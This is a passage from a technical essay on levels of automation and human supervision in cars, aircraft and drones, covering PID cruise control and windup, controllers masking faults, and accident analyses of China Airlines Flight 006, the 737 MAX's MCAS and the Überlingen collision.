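| Holding speed (manipulator) | 1: measures the speed and displays it | 1: compares it with the set speed | 5: chooses the engine power without informing her | 2: applies it once she has switched it on |
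| Emergency braking (rule-based) | 5: scans the road ahead | 5: predicts a collision by criteria she cannot see | 4: decides to brake and warns her | 4: brakes, unless she overrides it |
| Choosing a route (goal-based) | 2: collects traffic data according to her settings | 2: predicts journey times | 2: preselects a route | 0: does nothing |

The driver's tasks follow from the cells. Level 2 for acting means she must be ready to brake or switch off the cruise control at any moment. The 4s for emergency braking mean she must know how to override a false alarm, as well as keep her distance. The 2s for the navigation display mean she must remember her own settings when she judges a route, because if she set the display to avoid toll roads last summer, it will still avoid them.

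The grid omits the driver's most demanding task, watching for hazards far enough ahead to slow down gently, because no machine in the car does any part of it. The task would score 0 at every stage. A grid that starts from the equipment will leave out such functions, so an analyst has to list the functions of driving first and then determine which ones the car performs.

The whole grid is level 0 on the SAE scale, because basic cruise control does not respond to traffic and the levels do not cover emergency braking.

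### In, on and out of the loop

Many writers, especially on weapons and drones, describe the operator's role with a phrase instead of a number. A person in the loop takes part in each decision, so normally nothing happens without her. A person on the loop monitors a system that acts by itself, and she can intervene. A person out of the loop takes no part in decisions while the system runs.

*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, uses an eight-level NASA scale to define when a human is in, on or out of the loop. Its case is a fleet of uncrewed boats on naval surveillance. At level 1 the human does everything and "is the loop". At levels 2 to 4 she is in the loop, where she operates the boats with some computer support, assigns tasks to them, or selects from tasks the system proposes. At levels 5 to 7 she is on the loop. She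 can veto an action before it begins at level 5, but can only override it after it has begun at levels 6 and 7. At level 8 she is out of the loop, because she assigns a mission and then receives no news of it.

Level 4 in van Tuijn and colleagues' scheme has an exception that lets the system go ahead with its own proposal if the operator does not choose a task within a set time. That would be level 6 on the ten-level scale, where silence counts as consent, yet they class the operator as in the loop. Similarly, the "human-approved" mode in their design for safety-critical actions lets the system act after explicit approval or after a visible countdown has run out. A naval commander who read only the mode's name would reasonably believe that somebody had approved every such action.

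Van Tuijn and colleagues had two naval experts try an interface for level 4 and another for level 6 in a scenario that ran from low urgency to an acute threat. Neither level was clearly better throughout, so the researchers combined them. In the mixed version, the system gathers and interprets information largely by itself, the human can overrule its ranking of possible actions, and only routine manoeuvres, such as keeping the boats clear of one another, go ahead automatically. Two more experts evaluated this version and also preferred different levels at different steps. These results are a reason to test mixed levels, but they don't show that mixed levels are safer, because they rest on the opinions of four people whose performance wasn't measured. Van Tuijn and colleagues also list a risk that operators will misunderstand who is in control.

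Kaliardos examines similar terms for urban air taxis, taken from a plan by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), where he works: human within, on and over the loop. "Over" means that the human monitors passively until the automation alerts her that she has to act. He objects that "on the loop", or supervisory control, can cover almost anything. Airline pilots already engage the autopilot, take direct control when necessary and respond to cockpit alerts, so one ordinary flight seems to fit all three categories.

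### One label per aircraft

Kaliardos objects more broadly to giving an entire aircraft a level of automation. When a manufacturer applies for approval of a new type, technical specialists examine potentially hundreds of functions and subfunctions. They look at how the manufacturer has implemented each one, what assumptions about the pilot it relies on, and how it interacts with the others. They don't use automation categories, because these hide the details the approval depends on.

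He uses the SAE variables to show how quickly the details multiply. The three functions are speed control, steering and responding to events. Each has a normal and a fallback mode, which makes six. Each of these involves both performing the function and judging whether conditions are suitable for it, which makes 12. Separating decisions from actions brings the total to 24. If either the driver or the car could take each of the 24, there would be 2<sup>24</sup>, or nearly 17 million, ways to divide the work. Most of these would be absurd, but six levels are still few for describing so many possibilities.

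Airlines learned a similar lesson about flight path automation, according to a report for the FAA that Jamieson and Skraaning quote. Several had started with rigid levels and then dropped them, because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently. The airlines' revised policies let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) now starts from the principle that tasks are automated, rather than aircraft. It has four categories for a task:

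- **Assistive** automation helps the pilot but cannot perform the task itself.
- **Supervised** automation performs the task while the pilot monitors it, ready to correct it or take over.
- **Alternative** automation needs no supervision while it is running, but it may not work in all conditions, and the pilot performs the task when it doesn't.
- **Autonomous** automation leaves the pilot no means of performing the task, so it has to handle every possible operating condition.

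Each category on this scale specifies whether the pilot must monitor the task and whether she can perform it. Whoever approves the system still has to consider how the tasks combine. The FAA warns that the combined complexity of the automated tasks can become a significant risk, because the pilot has to predict what they will do in time to intervene.

Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers want to abandon levels altogether, but reply that engineers must still work out what the human and the machine each do, and how they depend on each other, before anyone can design an interface. They are right, and this answers part of the objection. Assigning levels to single tasks and stages avoids the mistake of giving a whole aircraft one level. The close examination that Kaliardos describes is still necessary, because one system at D2 may give the operator half a second to intervene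 and another may give half a minute. The Airbus framework was also an initial version, and its developers still planned to collect data on whether it could predict performance.

### Whether levels predict performance

A designer could use a scale to choose how much to automate if higher levels of automation had consistent effects on people. The leading hypothesis about these effects is that more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens performance when it fails. This is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

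Early experiments gave it partial support. Endsley and Kiris compared five levels, and in the results that Gawron reproduces, people did best after manual control and worst after full automation. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had 30 people perform a simulated control task. Automating the action stage helped them most in normal operation but hurt their recovery after a failure. Automating the choice of option, however, lowered their workload and improved their situation awareness.

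In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the lumberjack hypothesis with a meta-analysis that some of them published in 2014. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which rises with higher levels and later stages. Few of its 18 experiments reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis compared rankings using Kendall's tau. This statistic is +1 if the more automated condition in every pair ranks higher on the measure in question, and −1 if it ranks lower in every pair. It shows how consistently performance changes, but not by how much.

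The average tau was +0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for manual performance after the automation failed, and −0.29 for situation awareness. Workload tended to fall, with a tau of −0.24, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance. The trade-off looked much sharper in the six experiments where automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action, with a tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a failure. This suggests that people recover better if they have kept making the choices themselves. But only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, and both came from members of the same team, so the −0.90 is a weak basis for a design rule.

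In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) object to a different weakness. They study control rooms, and they list simulator studies that go back to 1997, most of them done in one laboratory of the Halden Reactor Project. Only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used participants other than students, and the results of these four showed no common pattern. More automation went with better routine performance among airline pilots, worse performance among military personnel working outside their expertise, and no difference in the other two experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning concede that the meta-analysis's findings may hold for simple work that a student can learn in a few hours, but they see little reason to extend them to a nuclear plant.

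Jamieson and Skraaning wrote their paper in response to David Kaber, Endsley's co-author in 1999. By their account, Kaber agreed that the results were inconsistent and that research should move closer to real operating environments. He still wanted to keep levels, because they are convenient and designers should not give up the best tool available without a replacement. He proposed a finer-grained model and cited the SAE standard as a sign that practitioners find levels useful. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that a convenient model that predicts poorly is no help in safety-critical design, and that finer categories will not fix a faulty concept. They also recalled a workshop on automated oil drilling where a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful and nobody said yes. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) took a middle position, arguing that simplifying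 some parts of the model and elaborating others could meet some of Kaber's concerns.

Jamieson and Skraaning then published an experiment of their own, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear simulator carried out realistic procedures, either manually or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. Situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the hypothesis. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

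Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The most serious is that the failure was in a plant valve, not in the procedure system, and one would expect a working aid to help people deal with a broken valve. Second, the study measured situation awareness by asking operators to judge how important various plant parameters were, but an operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Third, the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures. Fourth, with eight crews in each condition, the study may have been too small to detect a real effect. Finally, the crews reported more trouble with being out of the loop as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given this too little weight.

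The first objection seems right about the lumberjack effect, but it also limits what a designer can learn from that effect. Operators must also handle plant faults while the automation is working, and for those the experiment found no penalty for more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that null results are still informative, and that they suspected the effect was trivially small outside the laboratory. Wickens and colleagues called the effect's application to real work an open question.

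A better test would make the procedure system itself fail, perhaps by skipping a step, after licensed crews had used it for a long time without trouble. Such crews are scarce, and a first failure can surprise each crew only once.

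## Manipulator functions, which carry out a commanded motion

A manipulator function produces the motion, force or steady value that the operator commands. Most of these functions use the same short calculation, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which responds to an error in three ways. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, cite a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, where 97 per cent of the controllers that regulate a process used PID control. Cruise control can work without the derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing.

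### Around the loop

In *Cruise control*, Murray and Åström (2019) simulate a 1,600 kg car with a set speed of 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The controller uses the error, the gap between the set speed and the measured speed, to calculate a correction, which here is a throttle setting between 0 (closed) and 1 (fully open). The throttle is the actuator, the part that physically acts on the process. It limits the whole loop because once it is fully open, the engine cannot produce more force, however large a correction the controller calculates.

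The controller calculates the throttle setting *u* from the error *e* with the proportional-integral law:

*u* = *k*<sub>p</sub> *e* + *k*<sub>i</sub> ∫ *e* d*t*

The proportional term responds to the current error. Murray and Åström set *k*<sub>p</sub> to 0.5, so if the car is 0.4 m/s too slow, this term opens the throttle by 0.2. With this term alone, the car would always settle a little below its set speed, because zero error would close the throttle. Even on a flat road, the car needs a throttle of 0.17 to overcome air resistance and friction.

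The integral term adds up the error over time. Adding up an error in metres per second over seconds gives a distance in metres, which here is how far the car has fallen behind an imaginary car that held exactly 20 m/s. Since *k*<sub>i</sub> is 0.1, each metre adds 0.1 to the throttle. The sum stops changing only when the error is zero, so the car returns to its set speed, and from then on the integral term supplies the throttle the road requires.

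When the simulated car reaches a 4° slope, the throttle goes from 0.17 to almost full. The speed never drops by more than 1 m/s, and the car is back at its set speed after 20 seconds. The throttle then settles at about 0.69, according to the model's equations. On a 6° slope, the throttle reaches its limit while the car is still below its set speed. Holding speed there takes a throttle of about 0.94, which leaves very little for regaining the speed lost at the start of the climb.

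The integral term then causes a problem called windup, in which the error keeps adding up although the throttle cannot open any further. This large sum has to shrink before the controller can work normally again, which delays its response (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2010). The car may therefore accelerate past its set speed for no reason the driver can see. One remedy, taught in the same lecture, is to stop adding up the error while the actuator is at its limit. Murray and Åström instead reduce the sum in proportion to the gap between the throttle setting the controller calculates and the setting the throttle can reach.

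### The same loop in aircraft, guns and drones

Autopilots, flight controls, gun mounts and drones use different sensors and actuators, but in each the operator chooses a value and the machine works to maintain it. The table lists what the operator still decides, which display shows that the loop is working, and the control effort, meaning how hard the machine is working to maintain the chosen value.

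| Function | What the operator decides | Display of the result | Control effort | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Set speed, and whether it suits the road | Speedometer | Throttle opening | Full throttle |
| Autopilot, heading hold | Heading | Heading and attitude indicators | Deflection of the control wheel | The autopilot's share of the wheel's travel |
| Autopilot, altitude hold | Altitude | Altimeter | Nose-up pitch and engine thrust | Full thrust, then a stall |
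| Fly-by-wire flight controls | The aircraft's movement from moment to moment | Attitude indicator | Position of the control surfaces | Full travel of the surfaces |
| Stabilised gun mount | Target, aiming point, when to fire | Sight picture | Speed of the drive motors, angle of the gun to the hull | Fastest turning rate, mechanical stops |
| Drone holding position | Where to hover, when to leave | Map position or camera image | Tilt and motor power | Greatest tilt or full power |

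In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick is linked to the control surfaces by electrical signals instead of cables or rods. Some systems only pass the command along, so each stick position corresponds to a surface position. In others, the stick commands a rate of roll or pitch, and a computer moves the surfaces as far as necessary to produce it, allowing for speed and gusts. McDaniel's *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation* classes systems that enhance the operator's response as "operator amplification", the lowest level on its ten-step scale apart from no automation. This seems too low for a rate-command system, because the pilot, though still flying by hand, can no longer tell from the position of the stick how far the surfaces have moved.

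Many fly-by-wire aircraft also have envelope protection, which *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) describes as preventing pilots from flying outside a predetermined range. It is a rule-based function built on top of the manipulator function, because it acts only when the aircraft approaches the edge of that range.

Without stabilisation, a gun on a moving tank or ship would swing with every bump or wave. Gyroscopes measure the hull's movement, and motors turn the gun the opposite way to keep it pointing where the gunner aimed it. The gunner can see that the stabilisation is working because the target stays still in the sight. But if the sight is stabilised separately, it can stay steady while the gun lags behind, so the system needs a separate check that the gun and sight line up before the gun fires.

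A drone holds its position in wind by leaning into it. Its remote pilot can't feel the wind, and she sees a steady picture and a fixed point on the map whether the drone is leaning 5° or 25°. If the wind strengthens after the drone has reached its maximum tilt, the drone drifts, and the pilot may not learn how strong the wind is until it is too strong for the drone to fly home.

### How a controller hides a growing fault

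Bainbridge warned about controllers that compensate for a developing fault, a problem engineers and accident investigators call masking. The operator watches the result, which stays normal because the controller increases its control effort. That effort is often shown on a display she seldom looks at, or not displayed at all.

Suppose that ice is slowly building up on one wing of an aircraft, and the autopilot uses the ailerons to keep the wings level. This takes a control deflection of 2° at first, and the deflection needed grows by 0.15° a second. The autopilot can apply up to 20°, so its margin of 18° lasts 18 ÷ 0.15 = 120 seconds. The attitude indicator shows level wings throughout that time, and then the aircraft starts to roll. By then the problem is two minutes old and the autopilot has no margin left, but a pilot who looks up at that point sees a bank of only a few degrees and will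 probably take it for a small problem that has just begun.

The integral term causes most of the masking. With only the proportional term, the simulated car would run about 1 km/h slow on the flat and about 5 km/h slow on the 4° slope for as long as the slope lasted, and the driver could tell from the speedometer that the engine was working harder. The integral term removes this error, so she can no longer tell. Engineers include it because operators want the speed they set, and the masking is a side effect of holding that speed accurately.

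### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet with 274 people on board. About 300 nautical miles from San Francisco, its outermost right engine lost power. Within five minutes, the aircraft had rolled over and fallen more than 30,000 feet. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the events from the flight recorder, and the times below come from its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986).

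With three engines producing thrust and the fourth producing almost none, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. A pilot would normally counter this mainly with the rudder. The autopilot could use only the ailerons and spoilers on the wings, so it held the aircraft straight by rolling against the turn. This also made the aircraft slip sideways, which added drag and slowed it further.

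| Time | Control wheel, to the left | Bank | Airspeed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° | about 2° left | 250 |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° | 3° left | 243 |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9°, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left | falling |
| 10:13:58 | at the limit | level | falling |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° | 23° right | 225 |
| 10:14:50 | about 20° | 64° right | 221 |

The engine had failed to respond to its throttle at 10:11:10 and went out completely at about 10:12:42. A minute later, the autopilot could apply no more control. Until then, the crew's main instruments had shown a steady altitude and nearly level wings, and the heading had changed by only about 4° in almost three minutes. For the first 15 seconds after the autopilot reached its limit, the attitude indicator seemed to show an improvement, as a slight left bank became level flight.

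The crew did see the engine gauges and the falling airspeed. The captain knew he had lost an engine and concentrated on the speed. He released the altitude hold and used a knob on the autopilot to lower the nose. When the aircraft kept losing speed, he disconnected the autopilot at 10:14:50 to lower the nose faster. The autopilot had been holding the wheel about 20° to the left, and within three or four seconds the wheel was back at the centre. Ten seconds after the disconnection, the recorder registered 59° of wheel to the right, the direction in which the aircraft was already rolling.

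The aircraft went into cloud, rolled through almost a full circle and pitched 68° nose-down. It lost 10,310 feet in 33 seconds. The captain saw the horizon line on his attitude indicator turn vertical and thought the instrument had failed, although the first officer's and standby indicators showed the same. The NTSB found no evidence of a failure and concluded that the pilots were spatially disoriented. The captain regained control only after the aircraft left the cloud at about 11,000 feet. Forces of up to five times gravity had torn large pieces off both sides of the tailplane. The captain landed at San Francisco. Two people were seriously injured.

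The NTSB named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. This was true until about 10:14. For the next 50 seconds, the attitude indicator, directly beside the airspeed indicator the captain was watching, showed a growing right bank. Masking explains why he had no margin left when the roll began, but not why he missed a bank of more than 45°, which the NTSB attributed to his fixation on the airspeed.

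It was then past two in the morning in Taipei, four or five hours after the captain's usual bedtime. The NTSB considered fatigue but rejected it as an explanation, partly because he had been alert to the situation as it developed. This is not entirely convincing, since a tired pilot might also stare at one instrument. McDaniel cites the accident as one of several in which the entire crew focused on a single problem. The NTSB's account is more favorable to the first officer, who warned the captain about both the falling speed and the bank, though he seems to have noticed the bank only around the time the captain disconnected the autopilot.

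The same engine had lost thrust on two earlier flights that month, and both crews restarted it at a lower altitude and continued normally. So losing an engine with this autopilot did not always lead to an upset. The NTSB concluded that the crew had more than enough time to prevent the upset, and its report made no recommendations, which seems a missed opportunity. Billings later grouped the accident with cases where automation was working at its limits and either it gave no warning or the crew did not notice. This suggests changing the equipment as well as the pilots' behavior.

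### Showing the control effort

Displaying the control effort does not ensure that pilots will notice it. On Flight 006, the control wheel turned as the autopilot worked, in plain view of both pilots. According to the NTSB, the wheel was not part of the captain's regular instrument scan, and he did not feel it move because his hands were not on it. Some newer aircraft provide even less indication of the effort. On Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft, the sidesticks stay still while the autopilot flies, so a pilot who wants to know the effort has to look at a display of the control surfaces. Boeing kept moving controls on its fly-by-wire 777, which required extra motors and added weight.

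A warning does not depend on where the pilot is looking. In the example of the iced wing, an alarm at 70 per cent of the limit would sound at 14°, after 80 seconds, and leave the pilot 40 seconds. An alarm at 10° would leave her 67 seconds but would go off more often when nothing was wrong, because gusts can briefly require that much deflection. The designer could make the alarm wait until the deflection had lasted ten seconds. This would filter out most gusts but leave the pilot ten seconds less in a real emergency.

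On Flight 006, an alarm set at 70 per cent of the autopilot's limit would have sounded when the wheel passed 16°. The wheel did so before 10:13:10, so the captain would have had at least 33 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit and at least 100 seconds before he disconnected it. He already knew about the engine, but he apparently did not know that the autopilot was about to lose control of the aircraft. The alarm would have warned him of this. It is less certain that he would have acted on the warning, because an alarm can also be one more distraction.

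Pilots can also come to depend too heavily on reliable warnings. Billings reports that some devices installed as a second line of defence, such as altitude alerts, became the main way pilots noticed a problem after a long period of dependable service. If pilots came to rely on an effort alarm like this, they would look at the wheel even less, and a broken alarm would leave them worse off than no alarm.

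The designer could also give the autopilot more authority. On Flight 006, the autopilot could turn the wheel 22.9°, compared with the 59° recorded after the captain took over. Designers restrict an autopilot's authority partly so that the pilot can overpower a faulty one. If this autopilot had been able to turn the wheel further or use the rudder, it would have held the aircraft longer, perhaps indefinitely. But if the fault had kept growing, the autopilot would also have masked it for longer, and the captain would have faced a larger force when he took over.

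Goodrich and Boer (2003), in *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation*, offer a rule for deciding when a warning is necessary. They studied cruise control for the carmaker Nissan and distinguished two ways to end an automated task. In management by exception, the machine continues until the operator notices a problem and stops it. They consider this suitable when the operator can easily detect the machine's limits. Otherwise, they recommend management by consent, in which the machine conveys its limits and clearly indicates when it stops. They put cruise control under management by exception, which is reasonable for a car on a hill, because the driver can hear the engine and loses only a little speed at the limit. The autopilot on Flight 006 also ran until the captain stopped it, but reaching its limit had severe consequences, and the limit was hard to notice, so by their rule it should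 have had a warning.

### What the operator has to do

The operator's first task is to choose the setpoint, and to change it when conditions change. At its weight that day, Flight 006 had a long-range cruising altitude of 37,000 feet on three engines, so 41,000 feet was no longer a sensible setpoint. The autopilot continued to hold 41,000 feet, and the aircraft lost airspeed. The first officer asked for a lower altitude three minutes after the engine trouble began, but the aircraft was already out of control when air traffic control cleared the descent.

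She also has to watch the control effort, and to do this she needs to know what is normal. A wheel turned 7° means little by itself, but it means a lot if the wheel was centred two minutes earlier. Nobody can watch every gauge continuously, so it is practical to check the effort whenever something changes, such as the load, the wind or an engine. Boeing's training manual for the 747 had a procedure that made this check unavoidable, but the captain did not follow it. After an engine failure on autopilot, the pilot was to adjust the rudder trim until the control wheel was roughly centred, and only then disconnect the autopilot. The wheel served as the gauge, and centring it restored the autopilot's margin.

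Knowing a machine's limits means knowing which controls it can move, how far it can move them, and what it will do at the end of its range. The NTSB thought that an experienced 747 captain should have known that his autopilot could not move the rudder. But a pilot who has read this in a manual may not remember it during an engine failure almost ten hours into a flight, so it helps if operators can easily identify and interpret the machine's limits, as Goodrich and Boer recommend.

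Finally, the operator must be ready to take over. The NTSB cites research showing that a pilot who has been monitoring needs time to work out what the aircraft is doing before she can control it, and that a deviation can grow in the meantime. The same manual advised pilots to hold the controls firmly whenever they disconnected the autopilot. Under McDaniel's rules, the machine should maintain "a safe or neutral state" until the pilot's first control input. On Flight 006, the neutral state was unsafe because a centred wheel let the aircraft roll. A better rule for this layer would have the machine keep its last correction until the pilot has hold of the controls. This is not always possible, because an autopilot that loses its sensor data may have to disconnect, as on Air France 447 in 2009.

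An operator who is ready to intervene must also be willing to do so. The NTSB describes two airliners that ran off the end of the runway, in Boston in 1982 and New York in 1984, after their automatic throttles had kept them well above the approach speed that the crews had entered. The airspeed indicators showed the error throughout both approaches, but the crews left the automatic throttles on.

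## Rule-based functions, which act when set conditions hold

A driver soon learns how cruise control behaves because she sees it working every day. A rule-based function in the same car, such as automatic emergency braking, may not activate once in ten years. If it does, she will have almost no experience of it and only a second or so to respond.

### States, conditions and exits

Engineers often describe a rule-based function as a state machine, a set of states, only one of which is active at a time, and the conditions for moving between them. The table shows a simplified state machine for automatic emergency braking, with illustrative thresholds.

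| Active state | What the car does | Condition for leaving | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Nothing | Sensors work and speed is above 10 km/h | Monitoring |
| Monitoring | Measures distance and closing speed | Collision is less than 2.0 seconds away | Warning |
| Warning | Sounds a tone | Collision is less than 1.25 seconds away | Braking |
| Warning | Sounds a tone | Danger has passed | Monitoring |
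| Braking | Brakes fully | Car has stopped | Holding |
| Holding | Keeps the brakes on | Driver presses a pedal | Monitoring |

In the Monitoring state, the system keeps comparing the time to collision with a threshold of 2.0 seconds. When the time falls below the threshold, the system enters the Warning state and sounds a tone. It stays in that state until one of two exit conditions holds. The driver can also end braking by pressing the accelerator hard, and a blocked sensor switches the system off from any state.

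The conditions that end an action need as much care as those that trigger it. For example, if Holding ended by itself after two seconds, a car stopped on a slope could roll into the obstacle it had just avoided.

Depending on the system's state, the same lorry at the same distance can lead to full braking or no response. The driver cannot tell from the road which to expect, so she needs a dashboard light or has to remember what she last switched off.

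A rule can fail even if the software does exactly what the engineers wrote. The input may be false, as when a radar registers a metal sign above the road as an obstacle in the lane. The rule may not fit the situation, as when it treats a lorry parked on the outside of a bend as an obstacle, although the car is going to steer past it. Or the driver may not know which rule is active, perhaps because she switched the system off in a car wash last week and forgot. These problems need different remedies, since a better radar would not help when the lorry is already detected correctly, and neither a better radar nor a better rule would help a driver who has forgotten that the system is off.

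### Choosing when to brake

Suppose a car is 40 m from a stationary lorry and closing at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The time to collision is the distance divided by the closing speed, 40 ÷ 20 = 2.0 seconds. If the brakes slow the car by 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, the stopping distance is

*v*² ÷ 2*a* = 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 m.

At 20 m/s the car covers 25 m in 1.25 seconds, so braking must start at least 1.25 seconds before the impact would occur. The next table shows the results for other thresholds, and for a wet road where the braking deceleration is only 5 m/s².

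| Braking starts | Distance left | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s before impact | 40 m | Stops 15 m short | Only just stops |
| 1.5 s | 30 m | Stops 5 m short | Hits at 36 km/h |
| 1.25 s | 25 m | Only just stops | Hits at 44 km/h |
| 1.0 s | 20 m | Hits at 32 km/h | Hits at 51 km/h |
| 0.75 s | 15 m | Hits at 46 km/h | Hits at 57 km/h |

Late braking is still useful because, on a dry road, braking that starts at 1.0 second removes 80 per cent of the car's kinetic energy before impact.

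The table covers only obstacles that stay where they are, and for those a threshold of 2.0 seconds seems best. But a car ahead may slow almost to a stop to turn into a side road, and leave the lane when the time to collision is 1.4 seconds. A system with a threshold of 1.5 or 2.0 seconds would brake hard unnecessarily, forcing the driver behind to brake too, while one with a threshold of 1.25 seconds would not brake. Since real emergencies are rare, a threshold set slightly too high can cause far more false braking than necessary braking.

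The driver may also be planning to steer around the lorry. Moving 2 m sideways takes about 0.9 seconds at a lateral acceleration of 5 m/s², so at this speed she can still swerve when it is too late to stop. A designer who wants to leave her that option must delay automatic braking until 0.9 seconds before impact, and if she does not swerve, the car then hits the lorry at 38 km/h.

Braking in two stages makes this choice easier. If the car brakes gently from 2.0 seconds, at 3 m/s², and then brakes fully 0.75 seconds later, it stops about 6 m short of the lorry on a dry road. If the obstacle disappears during the gentle stage, the car has lost only 8 km/h, compared with 22 km/h under full braking.

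The threshold should rise with the closing speed, because the latest time for braking is *v* ÷ 2*a*, or about 0.6 seconds at 10 m/s and 1.9 seconds at 30 m/s. A car with a fixed threshold of 1.25 seconds would brake unnecessarily early in town and too late on a motorway. The threshold should ideally also depend on the road's grip, but the car may be unable to measure that until it brakes, whereas the driver can see the rain and leave a longer gap.

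### A false input: MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines, mounted further forward, than earlier 737s. At a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), these engines make the controls feel lighter than certification rules allow. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which turned the stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) to push the nose down. MCAS acted when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle of attack was high.

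MCAS took the angle of attack from a single sensor. On 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21° too high on Lion Air Flight 610. Once the crew had raised the flaps after leaving Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, although the aircraft was not close to stalling. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board (DW, *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash*, 2019).

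MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly, which was much harder to survive than a single push would have been. According to the FAA's review of the aircraft, MCAS reset itself whenever a pilot used the electric trim switch and then released it, so correcting one push with the switch made another possible. If the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. Each push could turn the stabiliser by up to 2.5°. If every push reached that limit and the pilot trimmed back 2° each time, the stabiliser would be 2.5° further nose-down after five rounds than at the start.

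Boeing's safety assessment did not consider repeated false activations, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, which quotes the Indonesian investigators. Boeing also followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. The investigators concluded that these assumptions were incorrect and did not support Boeing's classification of the hazard as "major", two categories below "catastrophic".

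The false reading also set off other warnings, including a stall warning that shook the captain's control column. The NTSB later examined both the assumptions behind the assessment and how multiple alerts affect pilots, and made seven recommendations to the FAA. Three seconds may be a reasonable allowance for one clear fault, but these pilots first had to work out which of several alarms pointed to the real problem.

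The pilots also did not know the rule existed, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. The previous evening, another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft. They stopped the function without knowing what it was, by switching off the electric stabiliser trim, then flew on to Jakarta and landed. Their written report did not mention the switches. This suggests that a general procedure for an unwanted movement can work, though perhaps not reliably enough to justify leaving the explanation out of the manuals.

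On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed about six minutes after take-off, again after a false angle-of-attack reading had triggered MCAS. The *B737 MAX Return to Service Report* from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, calls MCAS the main contributing cause of both accidents. However, Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor, and did not think Boeing's part alone would have caused the accident.

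### A rule that did not fit the situation: Überlingen

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control. It exchanges altitude data with other aircraft and issues a traffic advisory to warn the crew of a possible conflict. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The computers in the two aircraft coordinate their first resolution advisories so that one crew climbs and the other descends. In the version airlines used in 2002, the computer chose the manoeuvre but the pilots had to fly it, and the system assumed they would start within five seconds.

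On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Just as he finished speaking, the Tupolev's TCAS issued an instruction to climb. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German air accident investigation bureau (BFU), gives this timing.

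| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller begins an instruction to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: climb. The crew start to descend | TCAS: descend. The captain does so |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats his instruction | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew report their TCAS descent |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: climb faster | |
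| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. Either instruction alone would probably have prevented the collision. Both aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet from 36,000 feet when they collided, so if one had stayed level while the other followed the same path, they would have passed about 1,100 feet apart.

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no assigned duties on this flight, pointed out that TCAS had issued a climb instruction. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The BFU thought it understandable that he considered this correct, because the controller had spoken first, mentioned the other traffic and then repeated the instruction. The controller also gave the wrong position for the Boeing, to the right instead of the left, so the instructor probably searched the wrong part of the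 sky.

The controller did not know about the TCAS advisories, because the system did not transmit them to the ground. The Boeing's descent first showed clearly on his radar screen eight seconds before the collision. He missed the Boeing crew's radio call because he was dealing with a delayed Airbus at another workstation. A colleague had gone to rest, and his employer had tolerated one-person night shifts for years. The telephone connection he needed was out of order, and maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert, which would have warned him roughly two and a half minutes before the collision.

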